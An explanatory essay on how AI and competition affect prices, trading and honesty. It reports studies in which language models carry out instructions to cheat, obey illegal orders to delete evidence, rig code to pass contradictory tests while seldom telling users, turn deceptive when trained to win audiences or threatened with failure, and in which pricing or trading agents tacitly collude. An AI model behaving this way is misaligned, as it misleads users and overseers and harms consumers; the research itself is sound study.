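Simulations show that software can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often this happens. Simulated demand is usually steady, each firm sells one product, and new competitors seldom appear. Calvano and colleagues relaxed such assumptions one at a time. When one firm entered and left the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%. In Garra's experiments, adding a third seller that charged random prices lowered the agents' prices more than any other change. Real markets differ from simulated ones in several of these ways at once.

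The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had no list of stations using the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps or in quicker response to a neighbour. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

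Margins didn't rise when stations with no local competitor adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose if both did. A 2020 version of the study found that the rise was about 28% and began roughly a year after both stations had adopted the software.

These details help distinguish the possible causes. If the software had simply found out what drivers were willing to pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. If speed alone had raised prices, as in the example of Alder and Birch, one adopter should have been enough. The need for both stations to adopt, and the year's delay, fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other. This is an inference, because the researchers couldn't examine the software. Petrol is also unusually easy to collude on, because it is nearly identical everywhere and German stations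 must report every price change to a public database, so rivals see it at once.

Fish and colleagues cite some evidence from other industries. Adams and others found that the share of pricing jobs requiring AI skills has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. This doesn't show collusion, because a markup can also rise when costs fall or when a firm gets better at charging eager customers more. It is reasonable to believe, on present evidence, that pricing software has raised prices in some markets with few sellers and easily visible prices, but nobody has yet shown that language models have done so outside a simulation.

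### RealPage and shared software

Rivals don't need to learn to coordinate if they all take advice from the same program. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, such as the rents tenants had agreed to pay, and that its software used the data to recommend rents for all of them. According to the complaint, some of the software's features also made landlords less likely to lower their rents.

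Suppose Alder and Birch both sent their planned premiums to one consultant, who then told each what to charge. They would hardly need to speak to each other to coordinate prices. Each would also know that following the advice was safer if the other did too, so the advice would be worth more to Alder once Birch had bought it.

Shared software can also make a market work better. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartment buildings and found that rents in those using such software rose more than elsewhere in good times but also fell more in bad times, which helped fill empty flats. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the average rent in the affected buildings.

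RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed that its software would not use competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and that it would train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old. It also agreed to change the features that discouraged lower rents and to accept a monitor. Landlords can still buy the software and use public information about their rivals.

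### What the law forbids

American federal law forbids agreements to restrain trade but not high prices in themselves. If Alder and Birch each buy separate software and the two programs learn not to undercut each other, there may be no agreement. Sharing software is legally riskier, particularly if it pools the firms' confidential data, but using the same product isn't illegal in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

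California went further in January 2026, when its antitrust law began to specifically cover any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends. The law applies to every industry and doesn't distinguish between public and confidential data. It also makes suing easier, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

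New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes but is stricter about them. It covers software that collects information on rents or leases from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of such software may break the law even if the data is public and nobody has pressured them. In November 2025, RealPage sued to overturn the law, arguing that it violates freedom of speech.

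Neither state's law clearly covers the behaviour in the simulations, where each firm has its own agent and the agents see only each other's prices. If Alder and Birch used the same language model and fed it each other's published premiums, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm under California's law, but a court would still have to find a conspiracy or coercion. Regulators have warned firms not to rely on such gaps. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote.

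Experiments suggest that warning the software would achieve less than a financial penalty. Garra found that adding a regulator's warning to the agents' instructions lowered prices but often left them above the competitive level. Prices came close to that level when the simulation instead deducted expected damages from an agent's profit, with larger deductions for larger overcharges. A real firm could program its software to count damages this way, but it has little reason to do so while the law imposes none on firms that made no agreement with their rivals.

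## What happens in financial markets where speed decides who profits?

A trading firm that responds a thousandth of a second late may earn nothing, whereas an insurer can take a week to respond to a rival's lower premium and still keep most of its customers. Financial trading also has the longest record of people handing decisions to machines because their rivals had done so. People still handled most transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, but computers now run nearly all trading in shares, currencies and government bonds. Most of the fastest software is not AI in today's sense, because it follows fixed rules that people wrote, but it still shows what competitive pressure does when people are far too slow to take part.

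### The race for a stale price

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell a share, and earns the spread, which is the gap between its two prices. Its offer becomes stale when news changes what the share is worth and the firm hasn't yet updated the price. Others can then trade at the old price for an almost certain profit at the market maker's expense.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the problem to exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if all traders see the news at the same instant and have the same equipment, one order has to come first, and the trader who sent it takes the whole profit.

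Suppose two trading firms, Ash and Cedar, watch a market maker that offers 200 shares at £10.00. News raises their value to £10.01. The firm whose order arrives first gains £2, and the other gets nothing. If this happens 2,000 times a day for 250 trading days, these gains total £1 million a year.

With equally fast equipment, Ash and Cedar each win half the races and earn £500,000. A faster data line costs £300,000 a year. If only Ash buys one, it wins every race and keeps £700,000, while Cedar earns nothing. If both buy one, they split the races again and keep £200,000 each. Each firm earns more by buying the line, whatever the other does, so both buy it and each ends up £300,000 poorer than if neither had. This is a relative-standing contest, and the £600,000 they spend achieves little except correcting the price a tiny fraction of a second sooner. The market maker loses £1 million in either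 case, and recovers it from other investors by widening its spread.

The contest starts again whenever someone builds a faster line. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a private cable between New York and Chicago that cost $300 million in 2010. Budish and colleagues studied price gaps between a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and a fund that holds the same shares. As traders got faster, the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

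A trader can choose the rules beforehand, watch the totals and switch the system off, but she can't approve each trade, because people need roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal and the race is over long before then. Even market makers who don't want to exploit other firms' stale prices face the same pressure, because they must cancel their own before a rival's software trades on them.

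### What the races cost

Ordinary market data record the trades that happened, so they show who won a race to trade but not who lost it. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's full message records for about nine weeks in 2015, which also include failed attempts, such as orders that arrived after the shares had gone and cancellations that came too late.

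The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly later than the losing one, and won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of them, often by taking stale offers from firms outside the top six.

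The average race was worth only about £2. Total profit from races came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of all trading, or 0.53 if the cost falls only on trades outside races. That is about 50p on £10,000 of shares traded. The average spread was a little over 3 basis points, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

They estimate that the prize is about £60 million a year in Britain and, for shares alone, about $5 billion worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to every stock market, and the British data are now more than ten years old. It also measures what the winners take from other traders, which can differ from what is wasted on the race. In the example, £1 million changed hands and £600,000 was spent on data lines.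 Budish and colleagues argue that firms keep joining the race until they spend the whole prize on speed, which would make the two amounts equal.

Investors have still gained a good deal from automated trading. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change from human to electronic markets clearly lowered trading costs, and think the cost of the races is too small for ordinary households to worry about. Software also keeps prices in line across markets, so a saver who buys a fund in London gets a price that already reflects that morning's news from Chicago. But most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. Savers benefit a lot when prices correct in a second instead of an hour, but they wouldn't notice any gain from cutting the delay from 97 milliseconds to 7.

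Exchanges could end the race without losing the gains. Budish and colleagues propose that an exchange collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and execute them together at one price. Ash and Cedar would both get their orders in on time, so they would have to outbid each other. The price would rise towards £10.01, and most of the gain would go to the market maker. *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* notes that large established exchanges have not embraced the idea. They sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, and those products would lose much of their value.

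### Two failures and the rules that followed

On 6 May 2010 an American investment company used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' report, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' software bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, made partly by hand and with software that took account of price, had taken the same company more than five hours. In what became known as the flash crash, American shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value within minutes and recovered most of it soon afterwards.

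The fall in futures stopped after the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds. Regulators then introduced halts for individual shares, and trading in an American share now normally pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average. They also lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market, which now halts when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. A firm that paused on its own to think could lose business to its rivals, but a halt stops them all at once. Halts can also cause trouble, as in August 2015, when more than 1,200 of them in one day made it hard to tell what many funds were worth.

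A software error nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a large American broker, on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the rollout triggered old code that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it lost more than $460 million.

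Giving people the authority to stop a system helps little if they can't work out what it is doing in the time available. Knight had plenty of people who could have intervened. Its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

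An automatic cap on Knight's total position would have stopped the losses much sooner. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already required brokers to have controls that block dangerous orders before they reach an exchange. It fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under that rule. In markets this fast, human review has to happen beforehand, when people set the limits that software will enforce.

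### Paying for an edge that has gone

Investment funds also use AI to predict prices over days or months, where speed matters less. The difficulty here is that a prediction loses its value as more funds act on it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how quickly this happens. Alpha is the return a fund earns beyond what its level of risk would explain. The time a newly found pattern takes to lose half its alpha is

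h = ln 2 / (θ + δ),

where θ is the monthly rate at which the pattern would fade anyway and δ is the extra fading caused by AI funds that trade on it. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. Their estimate for today is 18 months, which implies a δ of about 0.027.

A fund might be expected to give up AI once it stops paying. In the model, the gain from having AI is

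A − H − c + γ(φ − d).

A is the alpha the fund earns with AI, H is the alpha its human analysts would earn, and c is the cost of AI. The last term, which covers the manager's career, grows with φ, the share of funds that use AI, compared with d, a benchmark for the manager's peers. γ measures how much her reputation suffers if she acts differently from them.

Suppose every rival uses AI, which earns a fund $4 million a year and costs $4 million. Analysts would earn the fund $1 million after their salaries, so its clients would be better off with them. But if γ is 6 and d is 0.5, the career term is worth 3, and the manager's gain from keeping AI is 4 − 1 − 4 + 3 = 2. She keeps paying for AI that gives her clients nothing because dropping it would hurt her career. Meng and Chen call this a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

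The result holds only if career worries are strong enough. Without them, the sum is −1 and the manager goes back to her analysts. It applies most clearly to a fund that is only just willing to adopt AI, since a fund with cheaper AI would still make money. Savers may benefit from the contest even when the funds don't, because anyone with a cheap index fund gets the more accurate prices without paying for the AI behind them.

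The paper's evidence is weaker than its language suggests. It reports that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but this figure comes from a simulation that Meng and Chen tuned to match real filings. The fall in the typical AI fund's alpha from 3.6% to 1.0% a year is also simulated. They did search actual filings and found that all of the 50 largest institutions now mention AI, up from about a quarter in 2016, though an institution can easily mention AI without relying on it.

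Their use of the flash crash is also unconvincing. They define φ to exclude software that only carries out orders, but they count such software to get their 2010 value of 0.7. Their formula makes the fall 30% larger than the underlying shock, but by their own figures prices fell 6% to 10% after a shock of 3% to 5%, about twice as far. The adoption game is a plausible account of why funds might keep buying AI, but it still needs to be tested on real funds.

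### AI traders that learn to hold back

Software that sets shop prices can learn not to undercut a rival, and trading software may learn something similar. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates traders that use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in the pricing experiments. In each period the traders learn an asset's true value and decide how much to buy or sell. The more they trade, the further the price moves towards the true value, and the less they earn on each share.

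Suppose two such traders know that a share is worth 30p more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1p. If they compete, each buys 10,000 shares. The price rises by 20p and each earns 10p a share, or £1,000. If both hold back and buy 7,500, the price rises by 15p and each earns £1,125. A trader who bought 11,250 while the other held back would earn about £1,266, so each has a reason to buy more. While both hold back, anyone who sells to them gets 5p a share less than if they competed, and the price ends up 15p below the share's true value instead of 10p.

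Dou and colleagues found that their programs learned two ways to hold back from aggressive trading without communicating. One works when few others trade at random and many investors ignore short-term news, because the programs can then tell from the last price how aggressively the informed traders traded. After a large price move, all the programs trade aggressively for a while, which wipes out the gain from not holding back. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

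In noisier markets the programs can't read prices as well, but they often still avoid trading aggressively because of what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". A program that trades aggressively may lose money because random buyers push the price up at the same moment. It then scores aggressive trading badly and stops trying it, so it never learns that the loss was a fluke. After a lucky gain, the program repeats the trade, sees more typical results and corrects the score.

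Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, and it matters in court, but sellers in the example lose just as much whatever the behavior is called. A more serious doubt, as with pricing, is whether real firms would use programs that learn so slowly. Regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the broader family of trial-and-error methods, but nobody has yet shown that AI traders hold back together in a real market.

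### When many funds use similar models

Funds can also harm each other by making the same mistake. In Meng and Chen's model, the error in each AI fund's prediction is ρη + √(1 − ρ²)ν, where η is shared by all the funds, ν is the fund's own, and ρ measures how alike the systems are. Suppose 100 funds each have a typical error of 1. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), they largely cancel out, and the average prediction has a typical error of 0.1. If ρ is 0.6, the value Meng and Chen assume for today, the average prediction has a typical error of about 0.6, and adding more funds hardly reduces it.

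Funds with similar methods have lost money together. In August 2007, several quantitative funds, which choose investments by computer model, began selling at about the same time. Their sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held, so those funds had to sell as well. Models from different suppliers can still lead funds to the same conclusions if they are trained on the same prices and news.

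Financial authorities take the risk seriously but have little data on it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) observes that global technology companies control more of the AI supply chain than they did a year earlier, although new AI companies and more competition in hardware have given firms more choice. The FSB (2025) is concerned about how critical these suppliers are, how few of them there are and how easily a bank could replace one. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the FSB considers monitoring to be at an "early stage", with market correlations among the hardest to track. In a presentation the following month, Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat,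 described the increase in AI adoption as "not yet transformational".

The Bank of England has warned that widespread use of a few models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. In its 2024 survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44% of all those that British financial firms named, and only 2% of the firms' uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously. On these figures, a breakdown at a common supplier looks like a more immediate danger than a crash caused by identical AI traders. A bank whose supplier fails can't serve its customers until it finds another, but a fund manager may still refuse to sell when the fund's AI gives the same bad advice as everyone else's.

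### What is peculiar to finance

Most other businesses can come second without losing everything. A restaurant that is slower than the one next door still sells meals. If Alder settles a claim in an hour and Birch takes a day, Birch may lose some customers, but it has time for an adjuster to read the file.

Most businesses also don't share a single price that changes from moment to moment. When Knight's software went wrong, it moved the prices of dozens of stocks for everyone who traded them. If Alder's software starts overpaying ceiling claims, Birch's claims cost the same as before, and Alder has weeks to notice. But Alder and Birch have no exchange that could halt both their systems at once.

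Online advertising is more like finance, because software bids for each ad space on a web page in the fraction of a second before the page loads. Managers' fear of looking different from their peers and reliance on the same few suppliers don't depend on speed, so both could affect an insurer as easily as a fund.

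## Do people act less honestly when AI acts for them?

A homeowner who tells an AI agent to get as much money as it can from Alder hasn't told it to lie. If the agent adds a ruined carpet to the claim when only the ceiling got wet, he may never find out. Alder can create the same problem by telling its own software to keep payouts low. Researchers have mostly tested separately whether delegating to AI changes what people ask for and whether competition changes what AI systems do to win customers.

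### Ten rolls of a die

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but cheating in this task predicts behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport.

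In the first experiment, some of the 597 American participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** They chose the number to report for each possible roll, such as a 6 whenever the die showed a 2.
- **Examples:** They trained the program on one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always 6.
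- **A goal:** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let everyone except those in the self-reporting group choose whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

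The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Participants counted as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy, so a random choice had a 14% chance of counting as honest. But participants weren't choosing at random. Between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, while chance would produce one in six. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into categories.

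People now usually instruct AI in ordinary language, so the researchers asked 390 participants to write instructions for both a chatbot and a human agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share when people set rules instead. There was no clear sign that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than the human agent.

In another task, 695 people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35% tax on whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. People asked for nearly as much dishonesty from another person as from AI. The way they gave their instructions affected their honesty much more than whether the agent was a person or a machine.

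### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

Most people want to see themselves as honest and to have others see them that way. Someone who writes a rule to report a 6 when the die shows a 2 has written down a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only stated a preference and that the program produced the false report. Köbis and colleagues describe this as reducing the moral cost of cheating.

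The results fit this explanation, since people cheated more when they had to spell out less. But people who wrote rules also cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Delegating the lie may make cheating easier even when people give explicit instructions. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

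Earlier experiments without AI found similar behaviour. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let people choose how to divide money without learning how their choice would affect the other person. Many preferred not to know and took the larger amount for themselves. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) found that when a person delegated a decision and the delegate chose unfairly, those who lost out mostly punished the delegate.

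In a company, responsibility can spread across several people. Suppose Alder's chief executive asks for lower claims costs, and a manager sets this as the software's goal. The software learns to make low offers to claimants who seldom argue. The executive never mentioned claimants, the manager never mentioned low offers, and the software's supplier never saw a claim. Each can believe someone else was responsible, whatever a court might decide. Köbis and colleagues cite a real case in which ride-sharing software, told to maximise profit, prompted drivers to move to create artificial surge pricing.

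People don't always distance themselves from what AI does for them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced analysts to make a policy recommendation with help from an AI agent. On each of four analytical decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent's choice 86% of the time, yet more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The experiment involved nothing shameful, so people may still blame AI for a lie even if they claim its respectable work as their own.

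### Agents that do what they are told

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to human agents and to GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The table shows how often agents fully carried out an instruction to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Report every roll as a 6 | 42% | 93% |
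| Declare no income | 26% | 61% |

If people made the same number of these requests to machines as to other people, the machines would carry out more than twice as many. Models other than GPT-4 also complied with most such requests in a further test of the die task, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complying with 98% and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

In the tax task, when the principal wanted to declare nothing, 35% of human agents and 35% of machine agents refused outright and declared everything. But another 39% of the human agents declared part of the income, compared with only 4% of the machines. A human adjuster whose employer tells her to underpay claimants might similarly make offers that are only a little too low, or she might complain to a regulator. If Alder replaces her with software that follows the instruction exactly, claimants lose that protection. However, Alder may then have a written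 record of the instruction, which would help a claimant prove what happened.

The researchers also added warnings to the AI's instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4, but in the die task the three newer models still mostly cheated despite it. The most effective warning was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's message. It was less effective in the background instructions that a company gives the model. This makes the warning hard to use in practice, because a user who wants to cheat won't add it, and a company adding it automatically has to foresee each kind of lie.

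No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with 2026 models, but related tests suggest that models now differ widely. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) gave AI agents illegal orders from a company's chief executive. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused in one of ten runs, and GLM 4.7 always obeyed.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. Nobody asked the models to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Those three recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly told the user about it in only 27%. Adding a sentence that gave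 the specification priority over the tests eliminated the cheating. As in the die task, someone had to know in advance that the model would need this specific instruction.

Someone who wants an AI to lie for them can look for a model that will. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But in the two studies in which people gave written instructions, about three-quarters of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

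### Training a model to win an audience

Nobody in the die or tax tasks had to beat a rival. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to a model's honesty when its training rewards winning. The title comes from an essay by Scott Alexander, who used the name of an ancient god for contests that leave everyone worse off. El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in three steps:

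1. The model reads a real product description and writes competing sales pitches. Its instructions are to attract customers while staying true to the description.
2. Twenty simulated customers comment on the pitches and choose between them. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, using a different character sketch for each.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write pitches like the most popular one. In a version called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments.

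El and Zou used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing. They did the same with campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. They then used GPT-4o to check the results for misleading or unsupported claims.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so the trained model won about 56% of sales contests. The increases in deception are relative changes from rates that were mostly low to begin with. The sales and election figures also pair gains and harms from different models or training methods. The next table avoids this by using only text feedback and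 keeping each model's results together.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False or unsupported claims before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
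| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

Some of these changes are too small to be strong evidence. GPT-4o checked Llama's sales pitches three times, and two of those checks found the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training. The whole 14% increase comes from the other check. The largest increase, for Qwen on social media, was consistent across all three checks and amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

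"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. It refers only to text containing numbers that weren't in the source. For example, one post gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had reported at least 78. Campaign speeches also became more populist, as measured by charged phrases such as "take back".

The simulated audiences are a weakness, and some of their members were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou therefore showed pairs of pitches for 49 products to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This supports the gain in sales but doesn't show that false claims caused it. These people also didn't buy anything, so the test doesn't show whether buyers would return a product after finding that a claim about it was false, such as a watch case that wasn't silicone.

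When El and Zou described the simulated audience members by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

These results are reasonable evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a real market. They also provide little evidence about rivalry between firms, because the model learned from the audience's choices between pitches, and a monopolist could train its advertising the same way. Training another copy on pitches picked at random would help show how much of the change comes from pleasing the audience and how much from the training itself.

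### Agents that fear failure

Other experiments make AI agents compete or threaten them with business failure, without retraining the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and then revised their strategies. They became more deceptive without being told to deceive, and honest strategies did worse. But the simulation may not capture the effects of long-term reputation. A builder who lies about his skills may win one contract but lose later ones.

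In *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models tested chose harmful memes more often when their economic survival was at stake, by about 15 percentage points on average. Ozer and Nti tested pressure such as repeated failure or a threat of shutdown. When models only had to say what they would do in a work dilemma, their odds of choosing a shortcut rose by 40% with each increase in pressure, but pressure had no reliable effect on how often they cheated on the programming tasks. Pressure may have mattered more in *MemeEconomy* because the agents appeared to expect edgy content to earn more, so the threat gave them a reason to choose it. Both kinds of pressure differ from losing customers to a rival.

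*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put simulated sellers under pressure from higher platform fees, debt or a price war. When only the sellers' reputations protected buyers, deception was about equally common under all three pressures. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, nearly eliminated deception under higher fees and debt, and sellers also earned more. The warrants were less effective in the price war. This suggests that competition can weaken a safeguard that works under other financial pressures, though the result comes from one simulation.

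A market can also make agents less reliable without anyone intending it. In one part of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents came to use less text and answer less accurately, even though nobody had told them how payment worked or given them feedback. A buyer who cares mainly about cost may get careless work even from agents that have never lied.

### Whether competition corrupts people

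In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer pointed out that unethical conduct often cuts costs. If one factory employs children and lowers its prices, a rival that refuses to hire them may go out of business. But competition also makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour, so Shleifer didn't conclude that competition is bad for morals overall.

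Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how markets affect moral behavior in *Morals and Markets* (2013). Participants could take €10 or save the life of a laboratory mouse. About 46% took the money when they decided alone. When a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse, about 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later argued that repetition explained much of the difference, because people in the market faced the choice many times, and people who did so without a market also became less moral.

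A single experiment can mislead because its result depends so much on its design. Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) therefore had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition makes people behave less morally, and randomly assigned more than 18,000 participants to these tests. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. This is roughly equivalent to the share of people who act honestly falling from 75% to 72%. The results varied considerably between designs, so competition probably does more harm in some situations than in others.

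Stronger competition might not make things worse. In *The Morality of Markets* (2024), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole show that under fairly general conditions, more intense competition doesn't change the ethical choices of profitable firms that care about the consequences of their actions.

Suppose the insurers Alder and Birch each have 20,000 customers, earn a monthly margin of $20 on each, and lose 1,000 customers for every dollar by which the other is cheaper. If a misleading advertisement makes Alder's policy seem $1 a month better than it is, Alder gains 1,000 customers and earns an extra $20,000 a month. Now suppose customers become twice as quick to switch. The advertisement attracts 2,000 customers, but tougher competition has halved the margin to $10, so Alder still earns an extra $20,000 a month. If Alder's owners valued honesty at more than that before, the advertisement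 is still not worth running.

This depends on prices being free to fall. Candidates and social media accounts compete for votes and attention, which have no price, so the reward for a lie grows with the audience it wins. The argument also assumes that the firm can afford to act on its principles. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that intense competition may force very ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations to lower their standards. Something similar may have happened to the simulated sellers in the price war, since firms with thin margins have little money to give up for the sake of honesty.

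Honest firms can gain from competition when customers value honesty and can recognise it. An insurer that published an independently verified record of paying claims might win customers from one that only promised to pay. If customers can't tell the difference, as with Alder's and Birch's human review, the honest firm pays for something that brings in no business.

### When delegation and rivalry combine

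In these experiments with people, competition had a small average effect on honesty, while giving a machine a vague goal had a very large one. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that competition may harm honesty mainly by encouraging firms to delegate more. A manager who replaces her adjusters with software to keep up with Birch may not intend to cheat anyone. But people often balk at dishonest orders that software usually carries out, and the easiest instruction to give the software is a vague goal such as lower costs.

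Rivalry could also make the choice of model matter more. In the die task, an honest agent cost its principal at most 25 cents. If Birch's agent exaggerates what its policies cover and Alder's doesn't, Alder may lose thousands of customers and look for a less honest model. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in AI bargaining agents and warns of this risk when companies train agents to maximise financial gain. Once both insurers exaggerate, neither has an advantage over the other, and customers have policies that cover less than they thought.

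AI could also make lying less profitable. A customer's own agent could read both policies in full and notice when an advertisement doesn't match them. It is not known whether sellers' agents would then become more honest or just learn to fool buyers' agents. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) is a theoretical model of people who choose AI agents to deal with each other, and doesn't test how real people choose.

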